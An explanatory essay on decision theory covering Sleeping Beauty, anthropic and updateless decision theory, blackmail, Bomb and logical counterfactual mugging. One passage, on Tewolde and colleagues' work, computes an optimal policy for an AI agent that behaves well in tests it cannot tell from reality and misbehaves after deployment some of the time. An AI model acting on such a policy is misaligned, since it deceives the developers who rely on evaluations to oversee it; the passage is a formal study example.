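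If she then learns that it is Monday, a halfer raises the probability of heads to 2/3 and a thirder raises it to 1/2. In the green-room case, there are 20 copies whichever way the coin lands, so both rules usually give heads a probability of 90%. The exception is self-sampling with a reference class that contains only the green-room copies, which leaves the probability at 50%.

The driver's 0.6 is a thirder's credence. Schwarz shows that a halfer who follows EDT has no reason to depart from her plan. She gives each possible trip the probability it had at the start, so her expected value at an exit is still 4p − 3p². Schwarz took this as a reason to be a halfer, but a CDT thirder has no reason to depart from the plan either.

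A bet shows how the two questions interact. Each time Beauty wakes, she may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and she wants the largest total over the whole experiment. At a price of x, a policy of buying loses x on heads and gains 2 × (1 − x) on tails, so it pays off whenever x is below about $0.67. The most she will pay depends on both her credence and her decision theory:

| | CDT: the other waking's choice is fixed | EDT: both wakings choose alike |
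|---|---|---|
| Halfer | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Thirder | $0.67 | $0.80 |

The CDT halfer ignores the second waking and turns down good bets, while the EDT thirder counts it twice and accepts bad ones. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer count it once and bet as the best policy prescribes. This bears out Armstrong's remark that nobody can work out Beauty's credence or her decision theory separately from what she does.

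Recent writers still disagree about the credence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It draws on the philosopher Rachael Briggs's point that the bets work only against a halfer who follows causal decision theory, and argues that this is the wrong theory for the problem. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) considers a Beauty who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth rather than her expected winnings. Her best betting strategy is the same beforehand and on waking, and under it thirders are safe from Dutch books but halfers are not. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for 1/3 without relying on bets. It argues that Beauty is asleep for part of the two days, so finding herself awake gives her information, and that an outsider who came across her awake would also move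 to 1/3.

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues against judging the self-indication rule by how well it works with a decision theory. He grants that someone might reject the rule because it makes no sense as an account of evidence, but he sees no reason to adjust beliefs just because the rule combines badly with EDT.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong proposes that Beauty decide without a credence in heads. Thirders are right about the share of *wakings* that follow heads, and halfers are right about the share of *experiments* in which the coin lands heads. Armstrong thinks the usual arguments for having a single probability fail in such cases. Beauty can still work out what to do from premises both sides accept, namely the coin's chance of landing heads, her values, and the fact that her copies decide as she does.

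Under anthropic decision theory, she works out which decisions are linked to her own, then chooses as if she controlled all of them, using the coin's original probabilities. The links can be *self-confirming*, because if all the copies believe they will answer alike and act on that belief, they do answer alike. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2010), gives a similar idea, that you are all of the copies until you learn which one you are.

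One of Armstrong's principles is that a choice should not depend on how the decision problem came about. Suppose that Beauty also forgets everything before Monday but keeps her values and general knowledge, and someone offers to sell her those memories back until she has decided. Armstrong thinks she should not pay, because nothing in them would help her decide. If so, copies created on Monday should decide as a woken Beauty does.

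What Beauty should pay depends heavily on her values, though. In a version where the coin determines whether one or two copies exist, copies that want the largest total for everyone should pay up to $0.67 for the ticket, like a CDT thirder. Copies that want the highest average should pay only up to $0.50, because when two copies each buy a ticket on tails, their average gain is the same as one copy's gain from one ticket. Armstrong also distinguishes two kinds of selfish copy and finds that they decide differently. On this view, some of the dispute between halfers and thirders is about whom Beauty cares about.

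In the green-rooms case, the original probabilities give the group an expected loss of $20 from accepting, or $1 per copy, so both kinds of altruist refuse. But a copy that cares only about itself and already knows that its room is green gains $1 by accepting however the coin landed, because the losses fall on the red-room copies. Before waking, the same selfish person would expect to lose $1 from a policy of accepting. Linking the decisions removes the double counting, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency caused by values that refer to oneself.

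The drawback of Armstrong's approach is that it does not specify what Beauty should believe, including how surprised she should be to learn that the coin landed heads.

### Treating a forecast as another copy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, take the opposite course. They keep CDT and look for credences that make it agree with the best policy by the prior, which they call the *ex ante* optimal policy. They start from the idea that an agent in Newcomb's problem may be the predictor's simulation. If it gives this a credence of one half, one-boxing is better by

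0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

One worry is that a simulated agent might not care about the real agent's money. Neal replies that a person's identity changes from minute to minute, so refusing to care on these grounds would also mean not caring about one's own future self.

Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors that make mistakes. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might work by tossing a coin. On tails it simulates the agent once and predicts the same choice, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box. The agent then chooses once on heads and twice on tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, and one-boxing is better by about $332,667 in expectation.

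In their general model, the agent's policy assigns a probability to each of its possible acts. Other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, are called *dependants* if the probabilities of their acts are a function of the agent's. The question is whether the agent can treat each dependant as something that runs the agent a number of times, samples an act from each run and responds to the results. If it can, the agent might be any of these runs, and it divides its credence among them as a thirder would.

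For example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora, like Beauty, chooses twice and forgets in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then made the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and the opposite choice with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a credence of 1/7 to being the real one.

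What Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on how the dependants' probabilities vary with the agent's:

| Form of the dependence | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients | A fixed number of samples reproduces it exactly, and the best policy is stable for a CDT agent |
| Continuous, meaning that it has no jumps | More and more samples approximate it, and some sequence of stable policies approaches the best ones |
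| Differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere | Samples can match the slope at whichever policy the agent expects to follow, and the best policy is stable |

For the differentiable case, they also give a rule that doesn't need simulations, which they call *generalised generalised thirding*. It weights each dependant by how strongly its behaviour responds to the agent's policy.

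The results rest on a fact that Piccione and Rubinstein had proved for exact copies. With a thirder's credences, the gain a CDT agent sees in switching to an act is proportional to the slope of the policy's value in that direction. In the green rooms example, a policy of accepting with probability p is worth 6p¹⁸ − 26p², which has a slope of 108p¹⁷ − 52p. This is ten times the gain that the CDT copy calculated, and ten is the average number of copies in green rooms. No small change can improve the best policy, so a CDT agent following it sees no gain in switching.

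### Where the method fails

The slope can offer no improvement even at a policy that isn't the best. Dorothea has three stable policies. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best possible policy, worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the least of any policy she could follow, but she has no reason to leave it because the slope is zero at a minimum. CDT with the right credences permits the best policy, but she needs something else to pick it out. The obvious candidate is comparing whole policies by the prior.

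The credences are also strange as beliefs. Many different sets of them support the same policies, since adding a simulation whose answer the predictor ignores changes only the agent's credences. The agent must also sometimes suspect that it is someone who sees different things. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each has to allow that she might be the other, whatever colour she sees. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads has to give a credence of one half to being part of the forecast the predictor makes when the coin lands tails, which gives paying the same expected value as it had under the prior. But the agent gets this answer by remaining only half sure that the coin it is looking at landed heads, and many defenders of updating would not call that updating.

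The method fails for some kinds of dependence. If Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone with even the slightest chance of taking both boxes, its forecast jumps when that chance reaches zero. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such jumps are possible, there is a problem whose only best policy is unstable under every reasonable theory of credence. A theory is reasonable in this sense if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, regards its choice as making that copy's matching act more likely, and gives no credence to situations that its policy rules out. The positive results also require the dependants to randomise separately each time they act.

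A predictor that reads source code might also calculate the agent's probabilities without sampling any acts. Cooper and colleagues tried letting the agent identify with such a calculation, but the resulting advice didn't match the best policy or seem intuitive.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study how hard it is to find good policies for agents that forget. In some of their problems, a developer tests an AI agent in simulations that it cannot tell from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves well. Suppose the agent gets 0 for failing a single test, 10 for passing and then misbehaving after deployment, and 1 for behaving well both times. This is the absent-minded driver's problem with a payoff of 10 in place of 4, and the agent does best by behaving well with probability 5/9.

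Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists do not expect a fast method that always works. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer finished only about 28% of the 61 test problems. Tewolde and colleagues therefore mostly searched for the stable policies of CDT, which several faster methods can find. These methods reached the best value in the main reported cases where it is known. But Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the methods settle on a stable policy that can be worse than the best one by any amount.

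## What the policies earn and cost against predictors

When others can predict an agent, its policy affects which offers and threats it receives. A reputation for refusing blackmail keeps most blackmailers away, but a refuser who gets a threat anyway does badly. Whether the reputation is worth having depends on how often that happens.

### When refusing blackmail pays

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and does $10,000 of harm to anyone who refuses. It threatens only people it expects to pay, and its forecasts are right with probability R about payers and refusers alike. A payer gets a threat with probability R and loses $1,000. A refuser gets one only when the blackmailer is wrong, with probability 1 − R, and loses $10,000. Refusing is the better policy when

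(1 − R) × 10,000 < R × 1,000.

This simplifies to 11,000 × R > 10,000, or R > 10/11, which is about 90.9%.

| Blackmailer's accuracy | Expected loss of a payer | Expected loss of a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 |
| 99% | $990 | $100 |

An updateless agent therefore decides whether to pay based on the blackmailer's accuracy. It pays a blackmailer who is right 90% of the time and refuses one who is right 95% of the time. CDT and EDT agents pay both, because once the threat has arrived they compare losing $1,000 with losing $10,000.

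With these sums, refusing is better if payers get threats more than ten times as often as refusers do. If a blackmailer threatens everybody, payers and refusers get threats equally often, so an updateless agent pays. Suppose instead that the blackmailer predicts everyone perfectly but sends 5% of people a threat regardless of the prediction. Payers always get a threat and refusers get one 5% of the time, so payers get threats twenty times as often and the agent refuses.

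In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticizes functional decision theory (FDT) as presented in a paper that Schwarz had refereed for a journal. Schwarz considers a blackmail victim who can escape ruin by paying a single dollar, once, and thinks it would be insane not to pay. A commenter objected that FDT would recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand was small enough. Schwarz agreed, but answered that a blackmailer could be fallible and still reliable enough that FDT would recommend refusing. Both points follow from the formula. If ruin costs $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases.

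### A blackmailer with the agent's source code

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty and for predicting AI systems perfectly from their code, obtains its source code and writes a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system can stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay.

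A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand and loses nothing. If the researcher were sometimes wrong, and equally often about payers and refusers, refusing would be the better policy when the predictions were more than 60% accurate. This threshold is lower than before because the demand is two thirds of the harm instead of a tenth.

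A CDT agent that anticipates the researcher's demand would want to rewrite itself to refuse, unless the researcher already has a copy of its original code. If the agent expects that copy to pay, it expects to face the demand whatever it does, and rewriting itself to refuse would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

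Schwarz would instead protect the agent by giving it different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission refuses blackmail even by the standards of CDT. In the example with the $1,000 demand, pride worth more than $9,000 is enough. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such feelings, and would build a CDT agent that cares about others if the aim were success in a world like ours. A commenter replied that this confuses goals with strategies, and that if the goals can be adjusted, there is no standard left for judging decision theories. Pride is also less precise than a policy, because a proud agent refuses even the blackmailer who threatens everybody, and loses $10,000 each time without deterring the threats.

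### Bomb

The best-known case against the updateless approach is in the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise left the box empty. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict it again.

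CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. To see what an updateless agent does, let H be the harm of burning to death, in dollars, and suppose that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The expected losses by the prior are

- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × H
- Right: almost exactly $100

Left is the better policy if H is below about $10²⁶. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁷. The agent therefore takes Left, even though it can see the bomb.

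This is the same calculation as for blackmail, with a demand of $100 and a harm of $10 million, so the policy comes out ahead if the predictor is more than about 99.999% accurate. MacAskill's version assumes a far more accurate predictor, which makes the policy look better beforehand and the bad luck less likely.

MacAskill's objection rests on Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act that brings the most utility. Someone who sees the bomb has no uncertainty left. A strict Bayesian might say that nobody is ever entirely certain of such a thing, but MacAskill thinks a version of the principle for near-certainty would support the same objection. He considers the verdict he objects to much more implausible than the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT.

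The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a variant in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it predicts would cut off one of their own legs thirty years later for no further benefit. Its predictions are 99.9% accurate. Under FDT, the people who wake should still cut off the leg when the time comes.

### The defence, and what the simulation saw

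In comments under MacAskill's critique, Demski answers that the description of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, so an agent can fairly judge its policy by that rate. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that takes Left will do better than one that takes Right. Demski compares an agent that complains about the exception to a gambler who complains about a very good bet after seeing the dice. But the two cases differ, because the agent in front of the bomb can still save its life for $100, while a gambler who has lost cannot take back the stake.

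Another commenter gives a closer example, in which a predictor bets $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. The agent can refuse to pay after losing, but the predictor pays after losing only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid too. Someone who pays gains $0.50 per toss on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after every loss, and so never wins anything. The principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It rules out far more than walking into bombs, so a person who thinks one should pay the driver can't accept it as it stands.

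*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) recasts the predictor as an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return. Attacking a company that won't pay loses the extortionist money, so it first predicts whether the company will pay. A company that refuses to pay ransoms escapes nearly every attack and occasionally loses its data, and nobody finds that policy bizarre. But the extortionist has a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks. A real company also has a reputation to protect because it expects to meet more extortionists, while the agent in MacAskill's case is the last person in the universe.

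The original story also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, and the predictor should have forecast Left regardless of how the real agent would respond to a bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and an updateless agent survives. The dispute arises only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) rewrites the case to specify that it saw both, and replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

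If the simulation did see the bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that it has nothing to lose if it is simulated and everything to lose if it is real, so it should take Right either way. A UDT agent can't reason like this because its utility function cannot refer to "me". The commenter who raised the point thought it might partly explain MacAskill's intuition, and saw it as a real difficulty for applying UDT to people.

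Small doubts about the story also matter. Suppose the agent's prior gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who planted bombs by tossing a coin. If a life is valued at $10 million, a policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about $500, so the updateless agent pays the $100 instead. The two policies break even when the chance of fraud is about 1 in 50,000. Almost anyone who really found such a note would put the chance higher than that, so people's horror at the verdict is partly a sensible response to a slightly different case.

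The high stakes are also part of why the choice seems horrifying. A commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor's errors more common. With an error rate of 1%, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. An updateless agent that sees the fine in the Left box still takes Left, and loses $900 more than it would have by taking Right. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, but fewer people would call it insane.

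### Doing well as a type and choosing well

Schwarz's main objection doesn't depend on extreme stakes. Refusers as a group may well lose less to blackmail, but the victim has to choose in the situation they are in. "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," Schwarz writes. The first blackmail example, at 99% accuracy, shows how much the comparison depends on whom one counts:

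| People counted | Average loss of payers | Average loss of refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the blackmailer considers threatening | $990 | $100 |
| Only those who get a threat | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Both rows are correct. Defenders of updateless theories cite the first when they say their agents get more utility, and a defender of CDT can cite the second to say the same of CDT agents. Schwarz thinks the first kind of average is the one an engineer should use to decide what sort of agent to build.

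MacAskill also distinguishes what makes an act right from the best method for deciding, and proposes applying CDT separately to acts, characters and rules. On this view, it can be right to be the sort of person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas but wrong to cooperate in a particular one. Bentham's Bulldog similarly distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational ones.

Demski accepts the distinction but doesn't think it settles anything. Demski argues that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should prescribe the best acts, so a theory that gives different answers at different levels has a problem. A CDT agent would often choose a different procedure for future problems, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT. This is an advantage of FDT for someone who thinks the levels should agree. MacAskill doesn't think they should, and the definition of a good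 act doesn't require it.

Schwarz adds a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even as a type. Someone is deciding whether to have children, and having them would make their life miserable. They have reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT advises having children, because if it advised against this, the father would probably have had none either, and a miserable life is still better than never existing. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and happy. A commenter replied that the two agents are not facing the same problem, since only the FDT agent's existence depends on what its own theory recommends. The CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed a different theory.

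### Which problems are a fair test?

Comparing winnings is useful only if the problems don't favour one kind of agent from the start. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that Newcomb's problem favours irrational agents. They wrote that if a predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will end up rich.

Yudkowsky answered with the class of decision-determined problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reached it. A problem in which the predictor left the box empty for followers of some theory, whatever they would choose, would fall outside this class. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box based only on the choice it predicts, so an agent that took one box because that option came first alphabetically would also get the million.

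No agent can beat CDT on the problems Yudkowsky calls *action-determined*, where the payoff depends only on what the agent has actually done. A defender of CDT can say that these are the fair problems, because it is odd to hold someone responsible for what others expect of them. Yudkowsky argues for the wider class of decision-determined problems on the grounds that it includes the action-determined ones, so an agent that does best on the whole class also does best on those. People also treat each other according to what they expect, as the driver in the desert does, so the extra problems are not just a philosopher's invention.

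Bomb, blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker are hard to fit even into the wider class, because the payoff can depend on a decision the agent never has to make. Yudkowsky and Soares later allowed for this by letting the payoff depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior" in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to *depend* on that behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do best. If the dependence must be causal, a CDT agent will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent no longer controls. Schwarz thinks FDT does best in many fair problems only if "fair" is defined to suit it.

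Bentham's Bulldog offers a reversal of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor gives a million dollars to anyone who would take *both* boxes in the original. The payoff again depends only on what the agent would choose, though the problem seems rigged against one-boxers. An updateless agent can handle it by weighing the two problems in its prior. With perfect predictors, taking both boxes becomes the better policy once the reversed problem is about as likely as Newcomb's. The agent cannot collect both prizes, so the policy that wins most depends on which predictors exist. MacAskill makes a similar point about FDT as a whole, which would be a poor theory to follow in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

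Demski judges a policy by its expected value according to the prior that comes with the problem. If someone's prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, the best policy by that prior is still to eat whichever turns out to taste better, just as the best policy for the urn was to let each forecast depend on the draws so far. MacAskill misread the proposal when he objected that this person would have to keep choosing avocado after tasting both and preferring hummus. Demski adds that the measure is exact for any problem that can be drawn as a single-player game tree. UDT picks the strategy with the highest value from the root. CDT also requires the strategy to be the best one from each later point onwards, which costs it money in the tree as a whole.

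Scoring from the root is therefore well defined but not neutral, because it assumes that the branches which did not happen still count. Someone who denies that will score from the point the agent has reached. *Pragmatic FDT* summarizes the deadlock as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". Schwarz prefers to test which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. CDT generally does better by that test, though Schwarz admits to having no proof that it is the right test.

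*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that one side is asking which choices are rational and the other is asking which commitments to make. This repeats the appeal to loyalty to one's past self and has the same limit, because it gives someone who made no commitment and is now looking at the bomb no new reason to take Left. The post's author also thinks the framing ultimately fails.

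### Forecasts that do not follow the policy

These calculations all assume that the forecast changes when the policy does. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't work like that. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might go only by nationality. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT. Several commenters accept this verdict, since a Scot who takes both boxes is still a Scot and still gets the million. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) likewise treats the dependence between agent and predictor as an assumption of Newcomb's problem, from which one-boxing follows. Similarly, if a blackmailer chooses victims only by their wealth, payers and refusers get threats equally often, so an updateless agent pays.

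MacAskill also objects that the verdict must change somewhere between the passport-checker and the full simulator, so a tiny physical change could decide what is rational. But any rule that picks the best option has such thresholds. If a guest is choosing between two hotels and one slowly raises its price, at some point a one-penny increase will make the guest choose the other.

A harder objection is that nobody can say when two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. Whether it does the same sums depends on what the minus sign means there. *Pragmatic FDT* replies that an agent needs only a correspondence it can test and exploit, which the two calculators plainly have. Its agent starts with the CDT choice and departs from it only if it finds a probable match between its own decisions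 and something in the world, and can gain by acting on that match. This works well for copies and faithful simulations. When a predictor's model is merely similar to the agent, someone still has to judge how much the model's answer would have changed if the agent's had, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts there is any fact about that.

### An experiment with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, avoid the difficulty by letting the predictor read the agent's policy directly. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses acts to collect as much reward as it can. Most such programs are built on the assumption that their surroundings respond to what they do, not to what they are disposed to do.

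An *infra-Bayesian* agent averages over outcomes where it has grounds for assigning them probabilities. Where it has none, it keeps a set of hypotheses and scores each policy by its worst result under any of them. For example, one slot machine might pay out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, and the agent can't tell how the true rates are set. It plays the second machine, because the worst-case rate there is 40% rather than 30%.

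When an observation rules out a branch, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops that branch from its expected-value calculation. An infra-Bayesian agent instead adds the branch's value to a constant that it carries forward, which helps keep its later choices consistent with its earlier plans. A UDT agent does much the same when it keeps counting branches that its observations have ruled out.

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues used, the visible box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, forecasts one-boxing with probability

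p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

This equals α for an agent that always takes one box and 1 − α for one that always takes both. The agent gets $10 whenever the forecast is one-boxing, and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its policy is worth

10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11).

Only the last term contains p. Raising p increases the expected payoff if 20α is more than 11, so the agent should always take one box in that case and always take both if 20α is less than 11. At α = 11/20, or 0.55, every value of p gives an expected payoff of $5.50.

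| Accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.60 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.80 | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The simulated agent did what the formula prescribes. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, it took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, and its rewards matched the best available at each level. A CDT agent would take both boxes at every level and earn the amounts in the right-hand column. Aryal and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Bell and others that programs which learn the value of each act from experience can settle only on stable policies. The only stable policy in this game is to take both boxes, since the extra dollar is there whatever the forecast was.

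The agent's programmers gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on p, so it had nothing to learn and the worst-case rule made no difference. It tried a range of values for p and picked the best. The result shows that a working program can choose by policy instead of by act, and that doing so earns more when the predictor is accurate enough. It is weaker evidence about updating, because the agent sees nothing that depends on the forecast before it chooses. An EDT agent would also have switched at 0.55. To distinguish the two agents, the experiment would have to let them look into the box before choosing.

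## Learning by thinking: updates on logical facts

An agent can learn a great deal by calculating, without making any new observations. Someone who knows how to compute pi already has everything they need to find its 10,000th decimal digit, but until they calculate it, they can reasonably assign a probability of one half to the digit being even. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires an agent to be certain of whatever follows from what it knows. Real agents have this logical uncertainty, which Dai's "mathematical intuition" was meant to handle, and they reduce it by thinking. Updating on the result of a calculation can lead an agent away from its best policy, just as updating on a coin toss can.

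### The mugging with a digit of pi

In a sequel to counterfactual mugging, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100, and if it is odd, the predictor rewards agents that would have paid.

An agent that hears these rules before doing any arithmetic assigns the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. It then computes the digit and gets 8. Its probability for "even" rises to 1, so paying is now worth −$100, and an updating agent refuses. The agent received no new evidence from outside, and everything it now knows followed from what it knew before.

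*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why the agent would want to prevent this change of mind. Suppose an AI cannot compute the millionth digit, but can write a program that will compute it and meet the mugger on the AI's behalf. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should take the bet, so it writes a program that still pays after finding that the digit is even. Reflective consistency therefore seems to require a "logical prior" that never changes. An agent with such a prior would still pay if the digit were as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

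*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) likewise holds that a "stupid" agent, one that cannot compute the digit, should agree to pay. The difficult case is a smart agent built by a stupid one.

### What the other branch could be

Even someone who refuses to pay can agree that a coin that landed heads might have landed tails, but the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd. The predictor still has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd, and the agent's best policy depends on how the predictor does this.

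Nesov's predictor alters the agent's calculation. The 10,001st digit is 5, so in a mugging over that digit the predictor has to find out whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. Suppose the agent's rule is to pay if it calculates that the digit is *odd*. The predictor finds the step in the agent's code that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "false", and runs the altered code. The altered agent does not pay, so the real agent gets no prize, even though it would pay if its code were run unaltered.

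A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if the mugger used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi, since the predictor would have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that a distant digit has little to do with the rest of what an agent knows, so the predictor can change it in one place. Changing whether 1 is even would affect far more. Another question in the discussion was what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies on paper in the usual way would get 38, but someone who multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so there is no single step to change.

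The same problem can arise with pi. A predictor might find and alter one agent's calculation but miss another's because the second agent uses an obscure method, or several methods that check one another. The two agents could then get different payoffs merely because they calculate pi differently. Yudkowsky's class of decision-determined problems excludes such cases.

A predictor could also simply tell a simulated agent that the digit is even, without altering its arithmetic. If the digit is really odd, the simulated agent can compute it, conclude that it is in a simulation, and agree to pay. If the digit is even, the real agent confirms this and refuses. This policy collects $10,000 in the odd case and pays nothing in the even case. Its expected value under the prior is $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying, so the agent gains by computing the digit in this case.

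Another version of the problem involves no impossible world. Suppose that nobody can compute a certain digit today but everybody will be able to next week. Today the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 next week if the digit is odd. Next week, if the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the predictor asks for the $1. An agent that is sure to pay expects ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, and one that is sure to refuse expects nothing. The predictor only makes a forecast before knowing the digit, as an ordinary opponent might. This seems the best version of the problem, because an agent can't dismiss it by saying that impossible worlds make no sense. The agent can still refuse to pay for the same reason as in the coin version.

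Nesov also suggests treating the digit's position as the result of a random draw. There is then a possible world in which the predictor picked the 10,001st digit instead of the 10,000th. Schwarz proposes something similar for the agent's own choice. An FDT agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead of supposing that its decision function returns something it doesn't. This is possible, since some agents do choose A. Both proposals replace an impossible supposition with a possible one, but Nesov's doesn't help if the predictor was always going to ask about one particular digit.

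### Agent simulates predictor

In the logical mugging, an agent that pays gives up money in the only world that was ever possible. In *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher described, an agent loses money in the actual world because it can compute too much:

1. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can reason about the agent's design.
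2. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it forecast.
3. The agent now treats the forecast as a known fact. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee all this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to simulate the predictor would have treated the forecast as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

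*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) works through a formal version, which it credits to Slepnev, in which agents search for proofs. It separates two kinds of power, the time available for the search and the strength of the axioms. The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers the whole numbers. The stronger are the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), which prove that every theorem of PA is true.

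| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | Proofs in ZFC up to length N | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In both cases the agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

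In case 1, the agent doesn't have time to follow the predictor's search to the end. But there is a short proof in ZFC that the agent will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a larger payoff, so it takes one box. Tracing the agent's program step by step gives a proof of this in PA, so the predictor fills the box.

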